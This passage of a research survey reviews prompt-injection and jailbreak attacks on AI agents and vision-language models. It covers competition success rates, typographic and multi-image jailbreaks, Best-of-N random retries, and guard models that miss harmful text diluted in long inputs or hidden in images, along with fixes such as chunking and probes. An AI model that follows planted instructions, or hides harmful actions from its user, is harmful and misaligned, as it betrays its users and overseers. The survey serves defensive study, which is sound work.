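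These attacks succeeded more often in the middle or at the end of the document than at the beginning, whereas the padded jailbreaks tested on Llama and Qwen models worked best when the request came first. An attacker who can choose where to place text in a long file therefore has an advantage over one whose text lands at a random position.

Newer models did somewhat better. Averaged over the four tasks, the attack posing as an authority succeeded 83% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 61% on GPT-5.6. Without any attack, both models gave the answer the attacker wanted about 8% of the time. Many of these attacks only try to sway a judgment the user has asked for, which may be harder to resist than an order to do something unrelated.

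### What two competitions measured

Companies and governments have paid large numbers of people to attack agents, which is a harder test than replaying old attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that the AI security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks.

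The organizers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and tested them on 19 models. A single attempt got the model to break the rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the rate approached 100% for most models, and by 100 attempts nearly all the agents had failed in nearly every scenario. These rates are high partly because every attack in the set had already worked at least once. They show what an attacker can do with proven attacks, while the competition's own rates include many failed experiments.

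Gray Swan's later competition, reported by Dziemian and colleagues, covered only indirect injections. In each scenario, the attacker controlled one piece of outside text. To succeed, the attack had to make the agent carry out the harmful action and, usually, conceal it in its final answer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

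Overall, about 3% of attempts succeeded in each competition, but the second had different scenarios and a stricter definition of success, so the similar rates don't show that agents stopped improving. Attackers in the second competition also had more information than they normally would, since they could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

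Replaying 2,679 successful attacks from the second competition gives a better comparison between generations. They worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The gap probably overstates the improvement, because the set included attacks that participants had developed against the older model and none developed against the newer one. Still, this gap and the results on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 together suggest that attacks succeed less often against newer models. Neither comparison gave the newer model a longer input or more sources, so neither shows whether models improved faster than their inputs grew.

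A model's size and general ability don't reliably predict how well it resists hidden instructions. In the first competition, ability had little connection with resistance. In the second, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against one and 4.8% against the other. Developers' training methods seem to matter more.

Attackers can also reuse their work. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. One participant wrote 63 successful attacks from a single template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel. With small changes, the template worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

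### The arithmetic of repeated exposure

A success rate per attack does not give the risk of a whole task, because an agent may read many sources. Suppose one source in 1,000 is hostile. If each source is hostile independently of the others, the formula for repeated attempts also gives the chance of meeting at least one among n sources:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

If one source in 1,000 is hostile, an agent has about a 1% chance of meeting at least one hostile source when it reads 10 sources, and about a 63% chance when it reads 1,000. A hostile source does harm only if its attack works. If h is the share of hostile sources and s is the chance that a hostile source succeeds, each source causes harm with probability p = h·s, and the total risk from n sources is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

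The table uses the highest and lowest success rates from the second competition as illustrations.

| Sources read | Chance of meeting a hostile one | Chance of harm if s = 8.5% | Chance of harm if s = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.085% | 0.005% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.85% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.1% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 57% | 4.9% |

When the risk is small, it is roughly n·h·s, where n is the number of sources the agent reads, h is the share that are hostile, and s is the success rate per hostile source. To keep the risk constant as n grows, a developer has to lower s in proportion to 1/n. For example, if one source in 1,000 is hostile, limiting harm to one task in 10,000 allows a success rate of 1% with 10 sources, but only 0.01% with 1,000.

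Attack success rates differ 17-fold between the two models in the table, so the more resistant one could read 17 times as many sources at the same risk. The drop from 45% to 16% between the two Gemini models would offset a 2.8-fold increase in sources. The usual context window has grown about 250-fold since early 2023. If the number of sources had grown as much, success rates would have had to fall by the same factor to keep the risk steady. But more tokens don't necessarily mean more sources, and an agent that fills its window with one company's own files may read no outside text.

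This requirement is demanding, but it does not grow combinatorially. Doubling the number of sources halves the attack success rate the defender can tolerate. An attacker who plants one page reaches more victims, without extra work, as agents read more pages.

The calculation assumes that each source is hostile independently of the others, which can be false if, for example, hostile sources cluster. If an attacker posts a hundred copies of the same text on pages about one subject, agents will read none of them in most tasks but may read dozens in a task on that subject. The chance of reading at least one in a typical task is then lower than the formula gives, but the danger on certain subjects is much higher.

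The model's responses may also be correlated. A model might, for example, always resist 99% of attack templates and always fail against the other 1%. If a hundred hostile pages all used one randomly chosen template, the chance of at least one success would be 1%, instead of the 63% expected if the model's responses were independent. Real models are less consistent than this. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally succeeded against, at least half worked again, but many did not.

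The formula fits the results for Claude Opus 4.5 poorly. Participants made about 12,000 attempts in 37 scenarios, an average of 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 80% of the scenarios, but they broke 35%. Participants chose where to spend their effort, which explains some of the difference, but some scenarios were probably much harder to break than others. An average rate can therefore overstate the risk where an agent is strong and understate it where the agent is weak.

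In other cases, the formula understates the risk. Pieces of an attack in separate sources can work together even if each has no effect alone. A successful attack can also persist in an agent's memory and affect later sessions. Suppose an agent reads ten sources a day, one in 1,000 is hostile, and a hostile source has a 1% chance of planting a lasting instruction in the agent's memory. The chance of a new infection each day is about 0.01%. But if nobody removes planted instructions, the chance that the memory is poisoned after 100 days is about 1%.

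### Training models to ignore planted instructions

Developers can try to lower s by training. One approach, the instruction hierarchy, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2024, ranks the developer's system prompt above the user's message, and both above text returned by tools. The model trains on examples in which instructions of different rank conflict, and learns to follow the higher-ranked one. Adding sources doesn't complicate the ranking, since every web page has the same low rank. But the model still has to recognize the rank of each piece of text within one continuous sequence, and long inputs may make this harder.

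In adversarial training, the developer tries injections on a model, collects those that succeed and trains the model to complete the user's task despite them. With supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate what it did when there was no attack. With reinforcement learning, it receives a reward only if it finishes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

Training a model on one version of an attack may give little protection against another. Wang and colleagues further trained an 8-billion-parameter SecAlign model on examples of their single-segment attack. The attack's success rate fell from 63.8% to 53.3%, but rose to 81% when they slightly changed how they optimized the hostile text.

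A larger collection of attacks does not necessarily solve this problem. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. The team trained separate copies of the model on each collection, did the same with Llama 3.1 8B, and tested all the copies on 40 new tasks with three unfamiliar attack methods. The table gives the success rate of whichever method worked best.

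| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% |

In three of the four comparisons, the copy trained on the larger collection of attacks was easier to hijack than the copy trained on the smaller one. Neither copy was an untrained model, so the comparisons do not show that training made agents less safe. The evidence is also thin. The largest gap is 19 hijacked tasks against 11, and the other gaps are only one or two tasks. For Llama, the collections were almost the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the team chose the 40 tasks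 because simple attacks had already beaten an unprotected Qwen3-4B on them, so the rates were measured on known weak spots.

He and colleagues think the likely cause is repetition. An attack tool that is rewarded for every success tends to reuse a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so a tool can satisfy them by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

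To check this, the team had a language model break the collected attacks into techniques. Another model graded, from 0 to 1, how well those techniques explained attacks from a separate method. If the tools had kept finding new techniques, the grade should have risen as the collections grew. For RL-Hammer, the grade leveled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and for PISmith it stopped improving early or declined. This supports the explanation, though the result depends on AI models' judgments of what counts as a different technique.

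PIPETTE, the team's own system, gives its attack tool an extra reward for a successful attack that the techniques found so far do not explain well. It also trains the agent to consider whether each action serves the user's request. In tests with about 250 attempts per task, attacks succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks across three models. When not under attack, the trained Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62% before training.

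Ordinary adversarial training had reduced performance on harmless tasks more. Llama's completion rate fell from 40% to between 26% and 30% after reinforcement learning, and to about 16% after supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned copies were also the hardest to hijack, perhaps partly because they had become worse at completing any task, including an attacker's. PIPETTE's result suggests that developers can avoid most of this loss, but its main tests used AgentDojo, one of the three short-input benchmarks on which Meta SecAlign 8B had also looked nearly invulnerable.

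In December 2025, discussing the agent in its Atlas browser, OpenAI said that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. If so, attack success rates can fall but won't reach zero, and an agent that reads enough outside text will eventually follow a planted instruction. The damage depends on what the agent has permission to do.

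## Images, audio and video as inputs

An attacker can plant instructions in a picture or recording, and a user can draw or speak a request that the model would refuse if it were typed. Attackers can also adjust pixel and audio values by tiny amounts, which they cannot do with text. But some leading models now refuse the simplest image attacks, and an image tuned to jailbreak one model often fails on another.

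### How pictures and sound enter the sequence

A model that accepts images usually combines a language model with a vision encoder, a separate network that turns a picture into lists of numbers. A small connecting network converts those numbers into the same format as token embeddings, and the software inserts them among the text embeddings. The language model then processes the words and the picture as one sequence. Audio recordings can go through an audio encoder in much the same way, and a video becomes a series of frames.

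An attacker using text can change only whole tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000 choices at each position, or about 16 bits. A small image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 color values, and the attacker can change each one slightly. An attacker with access to the model's parameters can use gradients to adjust all these values at once. In text attacks such as ObliInjection, gradients only help the attacker choose which tokens to try.

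Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much control such values give. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes its input, beginning with the embeddings. Fort took eight text models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, chose a random input and a random target sequence, and added adjustable numbers to the embeddings of the first few input tokens. An optimizer then changed these numbers to make the model produce the target exactly. The longest target that the attack could produce half the time followed this rule:

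t = κ · f · a / n

Here t is the number of output tokens under control, a is the number of input tokens whose embeddings the attacker can change, f is the fraction of each embedding that the attacker can use, and n is the number of different inputs on which the same changes must work. The constant κ depends on the model. It was 24 in the smallest Pythia model and about 128 in one with 1.4 billion parameters, where changing a single embedding could dictate more than a hundred output tokens. Across models, κ grew roughly in proportion to the length of the embedding. In the Pythia models, controlling each output token required changing 15 to 24 of the embedding's numbers.

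Replacing whole tokens gave an attacker far less control than changing embeddings. In the smallest Pythia model, the attacker had to replace about eight tokens to control one output token. The two methods gave roughly equal control per bit of input, so the advantage of changing embeddings comes mainly from how much information an embedding can hold.

The attack weakened only slowly as the distance between the altered embedding and the output grew. Up to 100 tokens between them made no difference. Beyond that, κ fell in proportion to the logarithm of the distance, and at 2,000 tokens it was still about 8, a third of its original value. If that trend continued, κ would reach zero before 10,000 tokens, but the model's context window was too short to test this.

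Fort pointed to image inputs as a practical danger because they enter the sequence as embeddings without first being converted to tokens. But none of Fort's experiments used images. Someone who sends a picture controls only its pixels, so they can produce only embeddings that the vision encoder can output.

### Altered images and the problem of transfer

Two studies from 2024 showed that optimized images can jailbreak open models. Qi and colleagues made a single image that jailbroke a model on many requests. *Image Hijacks*, by Bailey and colleagues, used optimized images to override a model's safeguards. To attack a closed model this way, an outsider has to optimize the image on another model and hope it also works on the closed one.

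Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether an image that jailbreaks one model also jailbreaks others, using more than 40 open models, in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They paired harmful questions with compliant answers and adjusted a single image to make those answers as likely as possible. The image always jailbroke the model it was optimized on within 500 steps, whether or not that model had received safety training. It failed on every other model, including those with the same vision encoder or the same language model. Optimizing an image against eight models together took about as many steps as optimizing it against one, and the resulting image jailbroke all eight but no model outside the group.

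The image attack transferred only between near-copies of a model, and only partially. On models that began with identical parameters and differed only in having extra training data, the image raised the score for harmful, useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. Further training of the attacked model also eroded the effect. The attack reached nearly the maximum score when the image was optimized on eight close relatives of the target. Few outsiders have eight close relatives of a closed commercial model, so this attack is much harder to use against closed models than against open ones.

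In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) report that images optimized on a single open model jailbroke other models more often, on average, than earlier optimized images did. During optimization, they repeatedly rotated, resized and moved each image and penalized sharp differences between neighboring pixels. They also rewarded answers with the right meaning instead of one exact wording. These constraints favor sturdy patterns, such as letters and shapes, over fine noise that only one model responds to. However, the three commercial models tested were small or old: GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku.

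Making a model misread a picture is easier than making it break its rules. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered images in ways people would hardly notice, to make models describe a different scene. They optimized the changes on three versions of CLIP, an open encoder that matches pictures with captions, without querying the target models. The attack succeeded 77% of the time on average across ten commercial models, including 77% on GPT-5.4, 82% on Claude 4.6 and 81% on Gemini 3.1. With the same encoders, the better of two earlier methods averaged 44%. More reasoning by the target model did not reliably protect it and sometimes strengthened the effect.

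This result probably differs from the 2024 one because the attacks had different goals. An attack that makes a model misdescribe a picture may only need to make the encoder confuse one scene with another, and encoders represent scenes in similar ways. A jailbreak also has to overcome the language model's learned refusals. Poor transfer of jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that an agent acting on photographs or screenshots is safe from other transferred attacks.

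### Text inside a picture

Typographic attacks put readable text in a picture and need no access to the model's parameters. In FigStep, the picture shows a harmful request above an empty numbered list, and the attacker types a message asking the model to fill in the list. Other attacks disguise the text. In one version of MML, the attacker mirrors the text and tells the model how to read it. CS-DJ breaks the request into three sub-questions and places them in a grid with nine distracting pictures.

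Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, compared these attacks on 313 harmful requests:

| Attack | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 3 4B | GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 0% | 1% | 13% | 29% | 73% |
| MML, mirrored text | 81% | 2% | 90% | 96% | 78% |
| CS-DJ | 28% | 32% | 29% | 60% | 84% |

FigStep had almost stopped working on the two commercial models, but GPT-4o usually complied when the text was mirrored. Resistance to one way of showing a request in an image evidently doesn't carry over to another. Success rates also depend heavily on the questions and the judge. In another study, described below, FigStep succeeded 20% of the time on GPT-4o.

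Adding an image does not in itself weaken refusals. GPT-4o complied with 1.3% of the requests as plain text and with none when the team added an unrelated, harmless picture. Using more distracting pictures also made little difference, although *Distraction is All You Need for Multimodal Large Language Model Jailbreaking* (2025) had credited the success of its attack, CS-DJ, to the many contrasting pictures. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues kept the grid and the three sub-questions fixed and used one, three or nine different distracting pictures. Success stayed at about 46% on Gemma and rose from 18.5% to 22% on Qwen, which could be chance. A change in the borders around the pictures was associated with a much larger difference on Gemma, 60% against 41%.

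Text attacks sometimes work better than attacks that use images. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared typed requests with and without an accompanying picture on eight models. Attacks succeeded 31% of the time with a picture and 35% without, although on one Qwen model the picture raised success from 31% to 47%. *PolyJailbreak* (2025) reports that text-only attacks generally beat earlier image attacks on closed models, partly because developers had improved safety training for images. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested requests presented as comic strips, and plain-text versions of the same stories sometimes worked as well or better. A new type of input gives attackers another option, but it raises the overall risk only where that option works better than the ones they already have.

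### Requests split across several images

An attacker can also spread a request over several pictures so that none of them looks harmful alone. *DMN* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests this on ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The attack puts each word of the request in a separate picture and adds five generated pictures that illustrate an invented legal case on the same subject. Five more pictures contain a distracting puzzle in which the model has to collect digits in a certain order.

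*MIDAS* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) hides fragments of up to three key words in six picture puzzles, while the typed message contains only placeholders. The model has to solve the puzzles to recover the words. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 2,676 test cases in which the harmful aim emerges from the relation between pictures, which may show, for example, the beginning and end of a crime.

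| Study | Images per request | Models | Success rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | About 19 | 10 | 89% on average | 7% for the request as plain text |
| *MIDAS* | 6 | 7, four of them closed | 81% on average for the closed models | 50% with one image, 80% with six, on GPT-4o |
| Chen, Lu and colleagues | 2 to 4 | 19 | 15% to 88%, depending on the model | None |

Splitting the request across pictures accounts for only a small part of the jump from 7% to 89%. When Xu and colleagues drew the whole request in one picture, without the other components, the attack succeeded 35% of the time. Drawing one word per picture raised this to 48%. With the legal case and the puzzle included, the attack succeeded 82% of the time with the whole request in one picture, and splitting added only about eight percentage points.

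The number of images mattered little in itself. Adding ten blank images to the split request changed the success rate by less than one percentage point. A video attack in the same study, whose frames largely repeat one another, averaged only 9% success, compared with 5% for a similar still-image attack. In *MIDAS*, using more than six images did not help, and when only two key words were hidden, extra images sharply reduced success. Removing the puzzles cut the success rate from 80% to 22%, a larger drop than using only one image caused. Attackers seem to gain by giving the model more work, and extra images help only if they add to that work.

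Newer models resisted more of the attacks tested by Chen, Lu and colleagues. The success rate fell from 70% on GPT-4o to 15% on GPT-5.1, and from 50% on Gemini 2.5 Pro to 39% on Gemini 3 Pro. The team kept only test cases that had already worked on a small Qwen model, which raises the rates for models with similar weaknesses. Some weak models looked safer than they were because they misunderstood the pictures. Nearly half of the safe answers from LLaVA-1.5, an older model, resulted from misunderstandings, while 87% of GPT-5.1's were refusals that correctly identified the harm.

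These gains may not extend to stronger attacks. The attack by Xu and colleagues succeeded 83% of the time on GPT-5, the immediate predecessor of GPT-5.1. Some of the gap comes from different questions and judges, but the test cases also lacked the puzzle and extra material that made that attack effective.

### Random variations, tried thousands of times

In Best-of-N jailbreaking, software makes random changes to a request and sends one version after another until the model complies, so the attacker needs no ingenuity. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues scrambled the letters and capitals in typed requests. They varied the font, color, size and position of requests written in images, and the speed, pitch, volume and background noise of spoken ones. They used 159 requests from HarmBench and checked apparent successes by hand. The table gives the share of requests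 that eventually worked, with up to 10,000 versions of each in text and 7,200 in images or audio.

| Model | Text | Image | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% (Realtime version) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | Not supported |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

Image attacks were less effective than text attacks on every model that Hughes and colleagues tested with both. Audio attacks were somewhat more effective than text attacks on Gemini, although many of the team's other attacks on audio models failed. All these models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

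In every modality, success followed a power law in N, the number of versions tried:

−log(attack success rate) = A · N^(−b)

Each model and modality has its own constants, a and b. From the first 1,000 tries, the team could predict the final success rate to within 4.6 percentage points on average. Failures decline much more slowly than the formula for independent attempts predicts, probably because some requests are far harder than others.

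Under a power law, the first successes take few tries and the last ones take many. A hundred tries on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half of the requests. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, typed requests succeeded 41% of the time with 100 versions and 78% with 10,000, which implies an exponent b of about 0.28. If the law held, reaching 95% would take about three million versions. A provider that closes accounts after a few hundred near-identical requests would therefore prevent many of the later successes, but not the early ones.

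The variations matter as well as the repetition. With 500 tries on GPT-4o, varied text succeeded 22 times as often as the unchanged request. When resent, a successful version produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. Longer prompts and repeated attempts also reinforce each other. Combining varied retries with many-shot jailbreaking reduced the number of tries needed for a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274.

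### Reading the text in the picture

A guard model that reads only text can't block a request sent as an image. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) compares guards on harmful requests sent as text and as images. WildGuard blocked 100% of the text requests and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81%, but neither blocked any of the image requests. GuardReasoner-VL, which also reads images, blocked 99% in both formats. The model behind the guards refused most of the requests itself, so the overall attack success rate didn't show that the text-only guards had missed every image request.

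The obvious repair is to extract the text from the picture and give it to the guard. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, had the target model transcribe each image first. They measured how much this increased blocking, in percentage points, for harmful requests drawn in six ways and for harmless requests that can look suspicious:

| Guard | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
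|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | +84 | +69 |
| Qwen3Guard | +80 | +70 |
| Llama Guard 3 | +70 | +9 |
| ThinkGuard | +69 | +26 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | +17 | +28 |

Transcription restored most of the lost protection, but some guard models then blocked far more harmless requests. Llama Guard 3 had a much better trade-off between protection and wrongly blocked requests than WildGuard, so the size of this drawback depends mainly on which guard a developer chooses.

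The gains were much smaller against an attacker who could choose among 11 disguises, five in text and six in images. Zhang and colleagues counted a request as successful if any disguise worked. Without a guard, 89% of requests succeeded on one small open model and 94% on another. Even with the strongest guard and a step that restated each disguised request in plain words, 68% and 70% still succeeded. Averaging the success rates of single disguises would have understated the attacker's success about fourfold, because different disguises worked for different requests.

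Checking the extracted text both before and after restating it lowered the attack success rate to 43–69%, but with most guards, refusals of harmless requests rose to 83–91%. Some of these refusals came from the models themselves, which refused 26% and 60% of harmless requests with no guard. No tested setting kept attack success at or below 40% while refusing fewer than 70% of harmless requests.

### When only the combination is harmful

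Extracting text doesn't help if the words and the picture are harmful only in combination. For example, the question "Should I drink all of this?" is innocent or dangerous depending on the photograph. *MSTS* (2025) contains 400 prompts of this kind. Two models misunderstood them and responded unsafely more often than they did to text-only equivalents.

*Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (Lv, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on sets of pictures that are individually harmless. In one set, pictures of scattered pills, an empty bottle and a man lying down suggest an overdose when seen together. Half of the 574 test sets were harmful in combination, and the rest were harmless.

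| Filter | Harmful sets caught | Harmless sets passed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 6% | 99% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 16% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 67% |
| MiShield, trained on such sets | 92% | 90% |

Specialized filters missed nearly all of the harmful sets. The moderation service was at a disadvantage because it accepts only one image at a time and had to receive the pictures joined into one. GPT-5.4's rate also fell, from 76% to 59%, when it received joined pictures. But Llama Guard 4 did worst, even though *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes it as a classifier built for mixed text and images. A joint classifier can evidently accept several inputs without having learned to connect them.

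Lv and colleagues trained MiShield, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 2,294 sets of pictures, along with short explanations of how the objects in different pictures relate. It processes each set once instead of checking every possible grouping. Its 92% score is probably optimistic for real attacks, because the training and test data came from the same collection, and much of that collection was generated pictures. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 helped label the data, which may have inflated their scores too.

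Filters that check all the images together also help against deliberate jailbreaks. The 19-image attack by Xu and colleagues succeeded 89% of the time without a defense and between 65% and 78% of the time against four existing defenses. When the team had GPT-5 inspect all the images, with a warning that they might form a multi-image jailbreak, the success rate fell to 29%. This filter blocked only 2.5% of 200 ordinary multi-image tasks, but it adds a call to a large model for every request. Its designers also already knew the attack, and nobody in the test adapted the attack to get past the filter.

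Another approach is to examine the internals of the model that answers. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) proposes comparing what the model predicts from the image alone, from the text alone and from both together. In ordinary use, the image and text support each other, so a joint prediction that differs sharply from the separate ones is a warning sign.

A guard that reads images also has a vision encoder, which attackers can target with altered pictures. Nie and colleagues used their faint alterations to get unsafe images past content moderation. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes the reverse, an attack that aims to make four multimodal guards flag harmless pictures as unsafe. Enough false alarms could make a guard too disruptive for its operator to keep, even if nothing harmful gets through.

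## Safety filters that must read long inputs

Transcribing a picture gives a text filter words it would otherwise miss, but the filter still has to recognize the harmful ones. This is harder in long inputs because most guard models were trained on short messages. In 2026, two teams showed that common filter designs miss most harmful text once enough harmless text surrounds it, and both teams found fixes. The improved filters examine small stretches of the input or give more weight to the suspicious parts, and the computation they need grows roughly in proportion to the input's length. However, false alarms accumulate as a filter checks more pieces, and some harm is not visible in any single piece.

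### How far detection falls

*LongGuard* tested 13 open guard models on inputs of about 250 to 32,000 words. It took harmful and harmless samples from 17 safety benchmarks and placed each one in Wikipedia text, at the start, the end or one of three points between. It used only Wikipedia text that several guard models had already passed as safe. A good guard model should give the whole input the same label it would give the sample alone.

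At 250 words, the models caught 76% of the harmful samples on average. At 32,000 words, they caught 25%. The models differed greatly:

| Guard model | 250 words | 4,000 words | 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 84% | 81% | 69% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 92% | 87% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict setting | 88% | 80% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 56% | 9% | 7% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86% | 14% | 0.1% |

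On average, the models handled harmless samples about as well at 32,000 words as at 250. An operator who watches only for complaints about blocked requests would therefore not notice the failure on harmful samples. Part of WildGuard's sharp decline came from not answering in the required format, which happened on 40% of the longest inputs.

The drop also casts some doubt on an earlier result. Salmani and Lewis used Llama Guard 4 to label replies in conversations of up to 101 messages. If its input included the earlier messages along with each reply, it may have missed unsafe replies late in a conversation, in which case the true safe rates would be lower than they reported.

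When inputs contained only copies of the harmful sample, which rules out dilution, detection fell from 85% to 68%, a drop of 18 percentage points compared with 51 with dilution. Length alone lowers detection somewhat, perhaps because the longest inputs strain the models' context windows, but dilution lowers it more. The pattern held when the team replaced the Wikipedia text with chat logs, code or Chinese text.

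At 16,000 words, the models' detection rate was also 31 points higher for harmful prompts at the beginning or end of the input than for those in between. Filler on the same subject as the sample raised detection by two to four points. Shah and colleagues had found that padding on the subject of a request weakens a model's refusals most. The padding that works best against the model is therefore slightly worse at hiding the request from a guard, but the difference is too small to protect anyone.

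### From attention to verdict

A guard model classifies text using attention heads, components that gather information from earlier tokens. Each head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1, so added text can take weight away from the harmful text.

The team followed the effect through six of the models in three steps:

1. **Attention.** At the last token before the verdict, the share of attention on the harmful sample fell by a factor of three to five between 250 and 32,000 words. The filler took most of what the sample lost.
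2. **Score.** The model gives each possible verdict a score, and flags the input if the score for "unsafe" minus the score for "safe" is positive. This margin shrank in all six models.
3. **Decision.** In several models the margin fell below zero for many samples, and the verdict changed to "safe".

When copies of the harmful sample filled the input, the sample's share of attention rose and most margins held steady or grew. Across 48 combinations of model and input length, attention, margin and detection rate were positively correlated even after the team controlled for length (partial correlations of 0.56 to 0.83).

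Correlations can't establish the cause, so the team also hid parts of the input from the model. Hiding the filler raised detection from 48% to 70%. Hiding the harmful sample and leaving an equal amount of filler lowered it to 24%, which is surprisingly high when the model can see nothing harmful. This suggests that some detections at these lengths are little better than guesses.

The most attentive 5% of heads supplied between 28% and 52% of all attention to the harmful text. The team then selected the 5% that most consistently attended more to harmful text than to filler, and multiplied their attention to the harmful text by eight. Detection rose by 6.4 points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The selected heads evidently affect detection, but they account for only part of the loss.

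### Two repairs and their running costs

The simpler fix is to split the input into chunks of 64 to 512 words, check each one separately, and flag the whole input if any chunk is flagged. A harmful paragraph then makes up a large share of at least one chunk, no matter how long the document is.

The other repair sharpens attention in the selected heads. A head turns its raw score s for each token into a weight with this formula:

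weight of token j = exp(s_j/τ) / sum of exp(s_i/τ) over all tokens i

The temperature τ is normally 1, and lowering it widens the differences between attention weights. If one token has ten times the weight of another, setting τ to 0.5 makes the ratio a hundred. The selected heads already give harmful text more weight than filler, so lowering τ restores some of the attention the harmful text lost. This requires access to the model's internals, whereas chunking works with any guard model.

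The best settings varied with length, so the team's system looks them up in a table. It first runs the guard model on the whole input and keeps any "unsafe" verdict. These are average results for six guard models:

| | No repair | Chunks | Sharpened attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, F1 score | 65 | 82 | 76 |
| Many-shot jailbreaks caught | 74% | 100% | 80% |
| Padded jailbreaks caught | 65% | 81% | 75% |
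| Harmless samples flagged, main test | 17% | 29% | 22% |
| Tokens processed, 250-word inputs | 1× | 1.4× | 1.5× |
| Tokens processed, 32,000-word inputs | 1× | 2.9× | 1.8× |

The F1 score combines the share of harmful samples caught with the share of flags that were correct, with a perfect score of 100. Chunking works well on many-shot jailbreaks because most chunks in these prompts contain harmful examples. Mainly weak guard models improved. Llama Guard 3 gained 26 points on average across five tests, while PolyGuard did not improve.

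For chunking, the extra computation was 2.9 times the original at 4,000 words and hardly grew for longer inputs. The defender therefore needs a roughly fixed multiple of the computing time it takes to read the input once. The increase in false alarms is a bigger problem.

### Why an average dilutes and a maximum does not

A guard model has to process the whole input a second time. An activation probe avoids this by reading activations the main model already computes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Running these probes costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model for the same check.

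The simplest probe gives each token a score and averages the scores:

probe score = (1/n) · (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens, x is the list of activations for one token, and w is a list of weights learned in training. Suppose harmless tokens score −1, harmful ones score +5, and the probe flags any input with an average score above zero. An input with 100 harmful tokens and 100 harmless ones averages +2, so the probe flags it. If the same 100 harmful tokens appear in an input of a million tokens, the average is −0.9994 and the probe doesn't flag it.

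An attention probe uses a weighted average, with more weight on tokens that seem relevant. Harmful tokens can still be diluted, but it takes a longer input. If each harmful token gets 150 times the weight of a harmless one, the 100 harmful tokens hold 99% of the total weight in the short input but only 1.5% in the long one.

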